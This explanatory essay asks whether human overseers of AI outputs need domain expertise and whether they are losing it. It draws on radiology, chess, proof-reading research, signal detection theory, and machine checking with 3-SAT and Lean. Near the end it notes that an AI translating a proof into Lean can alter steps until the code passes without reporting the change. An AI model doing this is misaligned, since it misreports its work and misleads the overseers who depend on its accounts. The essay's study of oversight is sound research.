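# Domain expertise in the oversight of AI outputs, and whether overseers are losing it

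## What an overseer does and where expertise comes in

Human oversight of AI means having people check what AI systems produce or do, and correct or stop them when something is wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk uses. The overseer usually comes from the field in question. For example, a radiologist checks AI readings of scans, and a lawyer checks AI-drafted contracts. The assumption is that people have to know a field to catch mistakes in it. If that is right, relying on AI could weaken oversight, because people who hand work to AI systems get less practice at it and may in time know the field less well.

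In an Australian case from 2025, a welfare law researcher caught an error that trained reviewers had missed. The employment department had hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its compliance rules for welfare recipients. Near the end of the job, Deloitte's staff gave AI tools a source list and some draft citations to put into a standard format. The citations came back with errors, including works that do not exist. In a letter released by the Australian Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said that everyone on the team had been trained in the limits of generative AI and in reviewing its outputs against source materials. The team reviewed the outputs and corrected some errors but missed others. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, then read a passage that credited a colleague there with a book he had never heard of.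 *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Rudge knew "instantaneously" that the book was almost certainly an invention. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee.

Anyone who looked up every footnote of the 237-page report in a library catalogue would also have discovered that the book was missing, so this case doesn't prove that only an expert will do. Rudge's knowledge made him suspicious in the right place without any extra effort. Other welfare lawyers may have read the same report in July and noticed nothing, but nobody has counted them.

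### The jobs called oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. This definition covers quite different jobs.

Some overseers rate outputs for training. They compare two answers to the same question, and developers use their preferences to adjust the model. A rater who prefers a wrong but convincing answer does no immediate harm, but pushes the model towards giving more answers like it. Other overseers review outputs in use. For example, a radiologist checks an AI tool's suspected bleeds on a head scan before the report goes to the ward, and an error the radiologist misses reaches the patient.

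A newer job is approving the actions of an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, such as changing a company's software. The agent pauses before a risky step until the overseer approves or rejects it. The overseer has to judge the step before its consequences are visible, and often sees only part of the plan.

Auditing happens afterwards, when an auditor looks at finished work or at statistics over many cases. The system may then be retrained or the document withdrawn. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, and a day later it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

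Very few people can judge the output of work like that at all, and some of it goes beyond what any of them had achieved. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise systems that outperform them at the task. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides.

Overseers are often as short of time as they are of knowledge. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests, a task such experts used to do themselves. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 graded answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that helped them decide where to look, such as working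 out what the AI was good and bad at and concentrating on its weak spots. For that they needed to know something about the grader, which their knowledge of the subject didn't give them.

### Domain experts, trained monitors and four conditions

Overseers can draw on two kinds of knowledge. Domain expertise is knowledge and trained perception in the output's field, such as radiology or number theory. Oversight training is training in how AI systems fail and how to check them. Deloitte's team had at least some oversight training. One person can have both. In a 2024 research paper that introduced Google's medical model Med-Gemini, a section on head scans included a finding in the "basilar ganglia", a nonexistent part of the brain whose name combines the basal ganglia and the basilar artery. The Verge reported that nobody at Google caught the mistake in the paper or in the blog post announcing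 it. Bryan Moore, who caught it, is both a neurologist and a researcher with expertise in AI, so we can't tell from this episode which kind of knowledge mattered more.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to sort out what each contributes. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

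- Causal power: the overseer can actually change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does nothing fails this test.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is there and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
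- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises a university admissions system may have the other three and use them to do harm.

Competence is not listed as a separate condition because the other conditions already cover it. Being competent roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it. Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

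In this scheme, domain expertise mainly helps with epistemic access. A physician who has long experience with a disease is more likely to recognise a wrong diagnosis of it. Expertise sometimes adds causal power too, since a radiologist who rejects the machine's reading has to supply another one, though pressing a stop button takes no knowledge of radiology. Sterz and colleagues don't connect expertise to self-control or fitting intentions, but they think oversight training could help with all four conditions. They reach these conclusions by argument rather than measurement, and a course that "could" improve someone's intentions may well fail to. Still, the difference they draw between expertise and training seems consistent with experience. Being a good radiologist does not keep anyone alert through the three-hundredth scan, or make them willing to overrule a system when doing so means filing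 a report. Experts are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or rely on its failure to raise an alert, despite other available evidence.

### Telling good overseers from suspicious ones

The share of decisions an overseer gets right is a poor measure of whether they have enough epistemic access. If an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them are wrong, an overseer who approves everything without looking makes the correct decision 98% of the time.

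Psychologists have a better tool in signal detection theory, which they use to analyse how people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to oversight, with wrong or unfair outputs as the signal. It requires two numbers for each overseer, the hit rate (the share of wrong outputs they catch) and the false-alarm rate (the share of good outputs they wrongly flag). For example, two overseers might review the same 1,000 outputs. Overseer A catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good outputs. Overseer B catches 40% and wrongly flags 20%. The last row of the table shows B again, after B decides to catch as many errors as A.

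| Overseer | Errors caught, of 20 | Good outputs wrongly flagged, of 980 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 49 | about 2.5 |
| B | 8 | 196 | about 0.6 |
| B, flagging more | 16 | about 588 | about 0.6 |

The last column is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", which measures how well a judge tells wrong outputs from right ones, regardless of how readily the judge objects. Suppose every output gives the overseer a stronger or weaker impression of wrongness. These impressions follow a bell curve around zero for good outputs and a bell curve of the same width around a higher value for wrong ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. The overseer flags any output whose impression exceeds a certain cut-off. This cut-off is the response criterion, which is how much evidence a judge wants before calling an output wrong.

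The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A scores 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5, and B scores −0.25 − (−0.84), or about 0.6. Someone who flagged outputs at random would score zero.

B's two curves nearly coincide, so most wrong outputs make about the same impression on B as good ones do. If B lowers the cut-off, B catches more errors but also flags more good outputs. To catch 16 errors, as A does, B has to flag about 604 outputs, of which one in 38 is wrong, compared with about one in four of A's 65 flags. If B instead matches A's low rate of false alarms, B catches about three errors out of 20. B cannot match A's performance by moving the cut-off, and would need to see a difference between good and wrong outputs that B cannot see now.

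A warning to be more sceptical of AI may only move the criterion, yet an experiment that counts only the errors people catch will record it as a success. Raising d′ requires better evidence or a better reading of it. Gaube and colleagues break this into three steps. The relevant cues have to be available to the overseer, who then has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Domain expertise plausibly helps with noticing and interpreting cues, while logs, source documents and uncertainty estimates help make cues available and can be given to any overseer, expert or not.

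The model is a simplification. Real impressions may not follow bell curves of equal width, and d′ alone gives a misplaced comma the same weight as a missed haemorrhage.

### The worry that overseers lose their skill

The classic statement of the worry long predates current AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and flight decks, where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to watch and to step in when something failed. Bainbridge argued that the designers had given operators a job that the system itself made harder.

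She argues that an experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. But physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. Knowledge fades similarly, since people retrieve best what they use often. Takeovers also tend to come when the process is already misbehaving, which calls for more skill than usual.

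Bainbridge thought that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and that classroom teaching would not stick without practice. Former manual operators monitored the first automated plants. She described these plants as "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was no easier, even when the operator never had to take over. People cannot keep up effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. A worse problem is that designers ask the operator to confirm that the computer is doing the job well, even though it is there because it does the job better than the operator. If it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. Her final irony was that the most successful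 automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Not all of this applies to someone who reviews contracts or proofs. A reviewer usually has more than a few seconds, and has no equipment to operate. The "impossible task" also depends on there being no easier way to check a decision than to make it again, which is true of only some outputs. But the points about practice and the next generation don't depend on control rooms, and Gaube and colleagues restate them for AI as a central dilemma of oversight.

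*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, puts the worry in a stronger form. It argues that overseers stay competent through practice, which the AI system now gets instead. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may lose the ability, developed by drafting hundreds of contracts, to sense a strategic omission. On this argument, oversight weakens as AI improves. To support its urgency, the article cites results on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Experts with PhDs score about 65%, while the best AI result rose from 39% in late 2023 to about 94% in 2026.

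Those figures measure improvement in machines, and the lawyer is a thought experiment, so neither is evidence that any person has got worse. Weaker oversight also doesn't always mean more harm. If A checks a system that makes 20 errors, 4 slip through. If a much better system makes 5 errors and the overseer's hit rate has fallen to 40%, only 3 do. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the remaining errors are, and there is no general reason to expect them to be the mild ones.

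### Four separate questions

Both versions of the worry run together several claims that could be true or false independently.

- Is expertise needed? That is, do people who don't know the field have a d′ close to zero, or are there outputs whose errors they can find by other means, as with a footnote and a library catalogue?
- Is it enough? An expert who would spot an error in a colleague's work may still pass the same error when it comes from a machine that is nearly always right.
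- Can it be replaced? Tools, oversight training or a second AI system might raise a non-expert's sensitivity to the level of an expert's. If so, a decline in expertise would matter less for oversight, whatever else it cost.
- Is it being lost? This needs evidence about unassisted performance, meaning how well people do the task with the AI system switched off. It also has to cover different groups of people: learners who may never acquire the skill, trained experts who may lose a skill they had, and a workforce in which retiring experts may have too few successors.

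## How experts notice errors

Research on expert perception began with chess, where skill is easy to measure. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how masters and weaker players thought about a position. The masters considered better moves, but they did not consider more moves or look further ahead. He also showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters rebuilt it almost perfectly, and weaker players did much worse.

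In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. After five seconds with a middle-game position of about 25 pieces, the master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. So the master's memory was better only for positions that made sense as chess.

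Chase and Simon's explanation was that masters see chunks, which are groups of pieces a player has met so often that each group registers as a single thing, such as a castled king behind its row of pawns. They assumed that everyone can hold only about five things in short-term memory, so a beginner could remember about five pieces, while a master whose chunks contain four or five pieces each could remember 20 or more. To identify the chunks, they filmed the players and timed the gaps between pieces. Players put pieces down in quick bursts, and Chase and Simon took a pause of more than two seconds to mark a new chunk.

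Three players make a very small sample, but the idea has held up fairly well. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later re-test, supported the two-second boundary and found that masters' chunks were much larger than in 1973. The result with random positions needs correcting, because experts keep some advantage even with scrambled material. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled 28 samples from games, music, programming and other fields, and found a correlation of 0.41 between expertise and recall of such material, or 0.29 after adjusting for studies that probably went unpublished. This still fits the chunking theory, because scrambling leaves a few familiar patterns intact by chance and experts know more patterns.

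Remembering a position is a different task from finding a mistake in it, but someone who knows what usually goes together will also tend to notice when something doesn't. Chase and Simon's chess master said afterwards that some positions had bothered him because they looked "unreasonable", although nobody had asked him to judge them. Chris Rudge's reaction to the invented book in the Deloitte report seems similar.

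### What radiologists see in a glance

Radiology offers a more direct test, because radiologists routinely look for something wrong. In a "flash" experiment, researchers show a medical image for a fraction of a second, too briefly for the viewer to search it, and ask whether it is normal. In the classic experiment, Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed chest X-rays to experienced radiologists for 200 milliseconds. The radiologists reached a d′ of about 1, compared with 2.5 when they could look freely. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) cites similar figures for mammograms, with a d′ of about 1 after a quarter of a second and 1.9 with free viewing.

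A d′ of 1 is far above guessing but far too low for clinical use. A radiologist at that level who catches 70% of abnormal images also flags about 32% of normal ones. At a d′ of 2.5, a radiologist with the same catch rate flags about 2% of normal images.

Radiologists' first impression of a mammogram doesn't seem to depend on seeing a tumour. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs of cancer appear* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) included mammograms that had looked normal when they were taken, from women who later developed breast cancer. Radiologists could sense abnormality in some of these after half a second. The signal is weak, and individual radiologists are not very consistent in detecting it. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists gave half-second impressions of the same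 images on two occasions. Only 13 were consistent enough to meet the study's minimum standard, and none met its standard for good consistency.

People without the training mostly lack this ability. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues, 2022) compared 16 radiologists with 18 final-year medical students. After viewing an X-ray for 200 milliseconds, the radiologists did well and the students were guessing. At 500 milliseconds, the radiologists improved to a d′ of about 1.5, while the students were still not reliably better than chance.

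More time may not help much either. Raat and colleagues gave 23 psychology students a short introduction to mammograms and the common signs of cancer, then tested them both with a half-second limit and with no limit. Their average d′ did not differ reliably from zero in either case. However, the instructions asked for a first impression, and the students spent only about four seconds on each image even when they could have taken longer. Radiologists in a clinic take about two minutes over a routine screening examination. The experiment is therefore evidence that untrained people's first impressions are no better than guessing even when they aren't rushed, but it didn't test what untrained people could find by searching carefully.

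In other experiments, untrained viewers had a sensitivity (d′) slightly above zero. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) trained 15 people with no medical background, whose average d′ was 0.27 at the start. They rated about 6,500 mammograms over nine sessions and were told after each image only whether they had been right. Nine of the 15 improved during training, but the gain had mostly faded 7 to 10 days later. The training also made nearly everyone more willing to call an image abnormal, which is a change in response criterion, not sensitivity.

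### First impression, then search

The usual explanation of these results is that radiologists work in two stages. They first take in the whole image at once and compare it with a stored sense of what such images normally look like. Anything that looks different draws their eyes, and they then examine it in detail to decide what it is. A novice has no such stored sense and has to search the image for abnormalities bit by bit.

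Eye movements fit this account. In a mammography study by Kundel and colleagues, which Bilalić and colleagues describe, radiologists' eyes reached two-thirds of the cancers within the first second. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* (van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 22 eye-tracking papers and found that experts typically reach an abnormality in half a second to two seconds in mammograms and CT scans, and in about three seconds in chest and bone X-rays. Novices usually take one and a half to two times as long. Radiologists are also less accurate when they see an X-ray one section at a time than when they see the whole image.

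Bilalić and colleagues tried to disrupt each stage separately. Turning the X-rays upside down made radiologists worse at judging whole images, much as people find upside-down faces hard to recognise. In a second experiment, a marker showed where to look, and viewers only had to say whether the tissue there was a nodule, a small round growth. Turning the image upside down made no difference in this task, and the students did much better than chance. The radiologists' lead over the students, measured in d′, shrank from about 1 to about 0.6. Nodules are simpler than many of the abnormalities in the first experiment, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a good part of the radiologists' advantage was in knowing where to look.

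The result that fits the two-stage account least well comes from Damien Litchfield and Tim Donovan, who gave viewers a quarter-second preview of a medical image and then had them search it through a small window that moved with their eyes. If the first impression guides the search, the preview should have helped the experts. It didn't make them more accurate, and in some cases viewers did worse with it. Sheridan and Reingold (2017), in *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, suggest that experts keep updating their overall impression as they search, and that the small window prevented this. That may be right, but it also makes the account harder to refute. In flash experiments, experts can sometimes tell that an image is abnormal without knowing where the problem is, and that kind of impression can't guide their search.

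Park, Azer and colleagues (2023), in *Contributions of global and local processing on medical image perception*, found signs of both processes. They showed 13 experienced and 13 inexperienced viewers each mammogram for half a second and then again for two and a half seconds. They used a statistical model to split performance into a graded overall impression and the all-or-nothing discovery of a particular spot. The experienced group had the stronger overall impression. The second viewing did not improve that impression, but it did improve their discovery of particular spots. The inexperienced group gained almost nothing from the extra time. Experts seem to get useful information from a whole image very quickly and then find more by looking closely. It is still unclear how much the quick impression guides the close look.

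Nobody has found an easy way to teach this skill. In the one controlled trial in the review by van der Gijp and colleagues, teaching novices a search strategy had no significant effect on what they detected. Students who learn to inspect an X-ray in a fixed order cover more of it, but *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) reports that in two studies this did not make them more accurate. An efficient search path probably comes from knowing what normal images look like, and copying the path doesn't teach that.

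### Proofs and programs

Most of what AI systems produce is text, code or mathematics, which people can't take in at a glance. *Expert and novice approaches to reading mathematical proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) tracked the eyes of mathematicians and first-year students as they judged whether short arguments were valid proofs. It found no evidence of skimming, although mathematicians sometimes say they skim a proof for the idea before reading the details, which sounds like the radiologists' two stages. The arguments might have been too short to need skimming, but *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) found no evidence of it in research papers either.

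The students also spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas, while the mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, apparently to work out why one line should follow from the one before. This matters because a proof can fail even if every statement in it is true. For example, an argument that assumes a theorem's conclusion and derives its premise proves only the converse of the theorem. Every line may be correct, so a reader can notice the error only by keeping track of what the argument is supposed to establish. Mathematicians usually reject such arguments, but some students accept them.

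Extra thought seems to help novices more with proofs than with mammograms. Annie and John Selden (2003) asked eight undergraduates to judge four student-written arguments. Their first judgements were right 46% of the time. By the end of the interview, after the students had reread and discussed the arguments but received no teaching, 81% were right. The sample is small, but the result makes sense. A student who has overlooked a gap in an argument may already know enough to see it, while someone who has never studied mammograms lacks the knowledge needed to read them.

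Experts are an imperfect standard for judging errors. Inglis and Alcock found that mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether even a short proof was valid, perhaps because they differ over how large a gap a proof may leave for the reader to fill. Experts also don't check everything. The nine research mathematicians interviewed for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* sometimes relied on other mathematicians having already read a proof.

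Programmers fall somewhere between radiologists and mathematicians. Hidetake Uwano and colleagues (2006) tracked the eye movements of five people as they looked for defects in short programs. The reviewers tended to scan the whole program before concentrating on parts of it, and those who spent less time on this scan took longer to find the defect. The scan is something like an overview, but it is deliberate and takes many seconds.

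Leo Gugerty and Gary Olson (1986) compared novices and experts debugging the same small programs. The experts were faster and more accurate, mostly because their first guesses about the cause were better, even though they had studied the code for less time. Novices often added new bugs while looking for the original one. Gugerty and Olson concluded that the experts' main advantage was that they understood the program better. An overseer who can spot odd-looking code but doesn't understand the program may flag a line without being able to say whether it is wrong.

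### Where expert perception fails

Experts miss a lot even in their own field. Waite and colleagues put radiologists' error rate at about a third for images that contain an abnormality, and say it has hardly changed in seventy years. In ordinary practice, where most images are normal, the rate is about 4%.

Expertise is also narrow. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and skill with chest X-rays doesn't transfer directly to mammograms. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reports that chess players did much better with positions from openings they played themselves. Outside those openings, a grandmaster performed about as well as an ordinary master. A few benefits may be broader. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in medical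 images are less easily fooled by some illusions. But an organisation that assigns "a lawyer" or "a programmer" to check an AI system's work may get less relevant expertise than the job title suggests.

In some fields, experience doesn't produce this kind of skill. Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who admired the intuition of fire commanders, spent years trying to work out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment has to be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and people need long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those cues. Fire commanders and chess players meet both conditions reasonably well, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein added that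 confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people can feel just as sure of a baseless one.

Overseers often get poor feedback on their judgments. A programmer who approves faulty code may see it crash the same afternoon, but a lawyer who approves a contract with a missing clause may not find out until a dispute years later, if ever. The lawyer can therefore review hundreds of contracts without learning which impressions to trust.

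Experts can also miss something obvious because they are looking for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists didn't report seeing it, and eye tracking showed that most of those twenty had looked straight at it.

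Drew and colleagues found that most radiologists searching lung scans for nodules missed an image of a gorilla. None of the people without medical training saw it either. The search for nodules therefore seems to have been the problem, and expertise at least didn't make it worse, although the study is often cited as a case of expertise making people blind. For an overseer, the danger is in working from a checklist of known failures. Someone checking citations for invented books may miss a conclusion that doesn't follow from the cited sources.

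### Does a judge have to be able to do the task?

People can judge some work they couldn't have done themselves, although some argue otherwise. Referees are the best example. Many couldn't compete in the matches they officiate, but their job only requires them to recognise fouls, and video replays can show whether they were right. Coaches who are slower than their athletes are a weaker example, because many used to play and may be drawing on old skill. Critics who have never made a film are also a weaker example, because it is hard to say how accurate they are when films have no correct verdict to check against.

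However, some evidence suggests that doing something can teach a person to see things that watching alone doesn't, at least for physical skills. Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues (2008) showed film clips of basketball free throws and stopped them at different points. Professional players predicted whether the ball would go in earlier and more accurately than coaches and sports journalists, who had also watched many throws. The players seemed to read the shooter's body before the ball left the hand.

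People can sometimes spot errors without being able to do the work themselves, so the claim is still too strong as people usually state it. Untrained viewers learned to sense abnormal mammograms from labelled examples alone, and many mathematicians can check a proof they could never have found. They do need to be able to carry out the individual steps of the check, such as seeing whether one line follows from another. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found that people's eyes moved in nearly the same way whether they were reading a proof to check it or to understand it. This suggests that checking a proof depends heavily on understanding it. Understanding a proof takes less skill than producing one, but it is still a lot to ask of someone outside the field.

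Most people acquire that understanding by doing the work, so a profession that gives up a task could lose the people who can judge it, even if judging doesn't strictly require doing the task. Experiments with learners address more directly whether people can learn as much when an AI system does part of the work.

### Human errors and AI errors

All of these experts learned their cues from X-rays of real patients or from proofs and programs that people had written. Human mistakes tend to come with other signs of trouble. A student who doesn't understand a theorem will often misuse the notation, and a rushed report usually has typos. Experienced readers learn to slow down when they see such signs. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is right, so their fluency is much weaker evidence of correctness than a person's.

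A cue that has stopped working can be worse than no cue. In the 2021 experiment by Raat and colleagues, the untrained viewers seem to have judged mammograms partly by how dense the tissue looked. Dense tissue is associated with a higher risk of cancer, but in this set the images from women who later developed cancer happened to be less dense than the normal ones, and the viewers rated them as more normal. An overseer who takes polished writing as a sign of care could go wrong in the same way.

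Of the ways experts notice errors, the quick sense that something doesn't belong probably becomes the least reliable when a language model wrote the text. A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, and its mistakes are often close to something familiar, like the "basilar ganglia" in the Med-Gemini paper. Bryan Moore caught that error, and Rudge caught the invented book. Their knowledge was specific enough that a plausible phrase didn't satisfy them. Less specific knowledge may protect much less against these mistakes than it did against those of human authors.

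Slower checking should remain more reliable, because whether one line of a proof follows from another doesn't depend on who wrote it. The sign error in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts is a kind that human mathematicians make too. But slower checking takes too long for someone with 15 seconds for each answer, like the overseers in the experiment by Faas and colleagues.

Overseers could also learn new cues for AI errors. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the errors would have to follow a stable pattern, and overseers would have to find out promptly which outputs were wrong. An organisation can provide this feedback by planting known errors or telling reviewers what they missed. Keeping the pattern stable is harder, because a new model may make different mistakes from the one reviewers are used to.

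## Outputs that can be checked without knowing the field

An overseer doesn't need expertise to find errors if a simple procedure will find them. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits. Verification, or checking an output that someone or something else has produced, is sometimes far easier than producing it. If all AI outputs could be checked this easily, oversight would hardly depend on whether people knew the field or were forgetting it.

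### Finding a solution and checking one

Computer scientists' standard example is a problem called 3-SAT. It starts from a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false. Each condition names three variables and a value for each, and at least one of the three has to match. The question is whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Here is a small case:

(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D) and (not B or not C or not D)

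Suppose an AI system proposes A true, B false, C true and D false. The first condition holds because A is true, the second because C is true and the third because B is false. Each condition takes at most three look-ups, so the checking time grows in proportion to the length of the formula. Engineers can turn many problems in chip design and scheduling into formulas like this one, and the person checking the answer doesn't need to know anything about chips or schedules.

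Finding a solution can be much harder than checking one. Four true-or-false variables have 16 possible settings, but 300 have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some methods avoid trying every setting, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit on how much work any method can save. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. If c were 0.1, this minimum would double with every ten extra variables.

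OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow, a theorist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm takes 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n) steps, give or take a constant factor in the exponent. That exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed c above zero, but the number of steps still grows faster than any power of n. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every setting unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Industrial programs already solve many real formulas by other means, and Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat them.

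The P versus NP question, which remains open, is whether finding a solution has to be harder than checking one. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that fast. A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most theorists think there isn't one, partly because so many people have looked for it. Another post on the same blog, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), acknowledges that this is "not mathematical evidence". The Exponential Time Hypothesis had similar support. But oversight by non-experts depends only on checking being fast, and checking a 3-SAT solution would stay fast even if P equalled NP.

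A more practical limit is that the overseer has no solution to test when the AI system reports that no setting works. No known method gives a short proof for every formula that has no solution.

The formula itself can also be wrong. Suppose a hospital wants a rota for night shifts, but the formula leaves out the rule that nobody works two nights in a row. A rota can then pass the check and still be unusable. The check compares the output with a specification of what the output should achieve, and getting that specification right takes someone who knows hospital work.

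### What Lean checks

A mathematical proof, like a 3-SAT solution, can be hard to find but easy to check. Finding one may take decades, but if the proof spells out every step, a computer can check each of them. Proofs written for people usually leave some steps out.

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs complete enough for a computer to check. It addresses the problem that no researcher can personally verify every result, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Users still have to trust Lean's core program, the kernel, but de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, points out that the kernel is small and that other programs can check an exported proof independently.

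Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much reading this can save. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, several mathematicians checked it intensively for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it. In 2026 dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a Lean version of the proof in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the Lean version has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

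Nobody has to read those lines to check them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a project to formalize the same theorem, ran the code through Lean on a machine with 96 processor cores. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that it passed. Someone who knew no number theory could have run the same program and got the same result. Another program confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 13 million lines matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

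That comparison matters because Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate "does not say that the statement means what you think it means". Lean detects nearly every gap in the logic but cannot detect a misstated theorem.

### What Lean leaves to people

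In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but misstate it, because they cover all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, yet Lean accepts it as well-formed.

People would notice this slip because they couldn't prove the false statement. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. For example, a definition might accidentally be so strict that nothing meets it. Any claim about all the objects it describes is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

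A Lean expert can easily check a theorem's statement when it fits on two lines, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means. Some of them define the sporadic groups, which are exceptions that fit no general family, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. A wrong definition of a sporadic group would probably leave the real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove.

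AI systems wrote the library that contains those definitions, whereas human experts have carefully checked Mathlib. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalization effort but fear that a hasty one would do lasting damage.

A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main theorem. About 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code. The three that OpenAI withdrew had none, and Lean would almost certainly have rejected the sign error. However, Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw Lean code and looked no further could easily have assumed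 it did.

Lean code can also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean can change a step until the code passes, without reporting the change. This matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument, but an overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the mismatch, because the Lean proof still establishes the theorem as stated in Lean.

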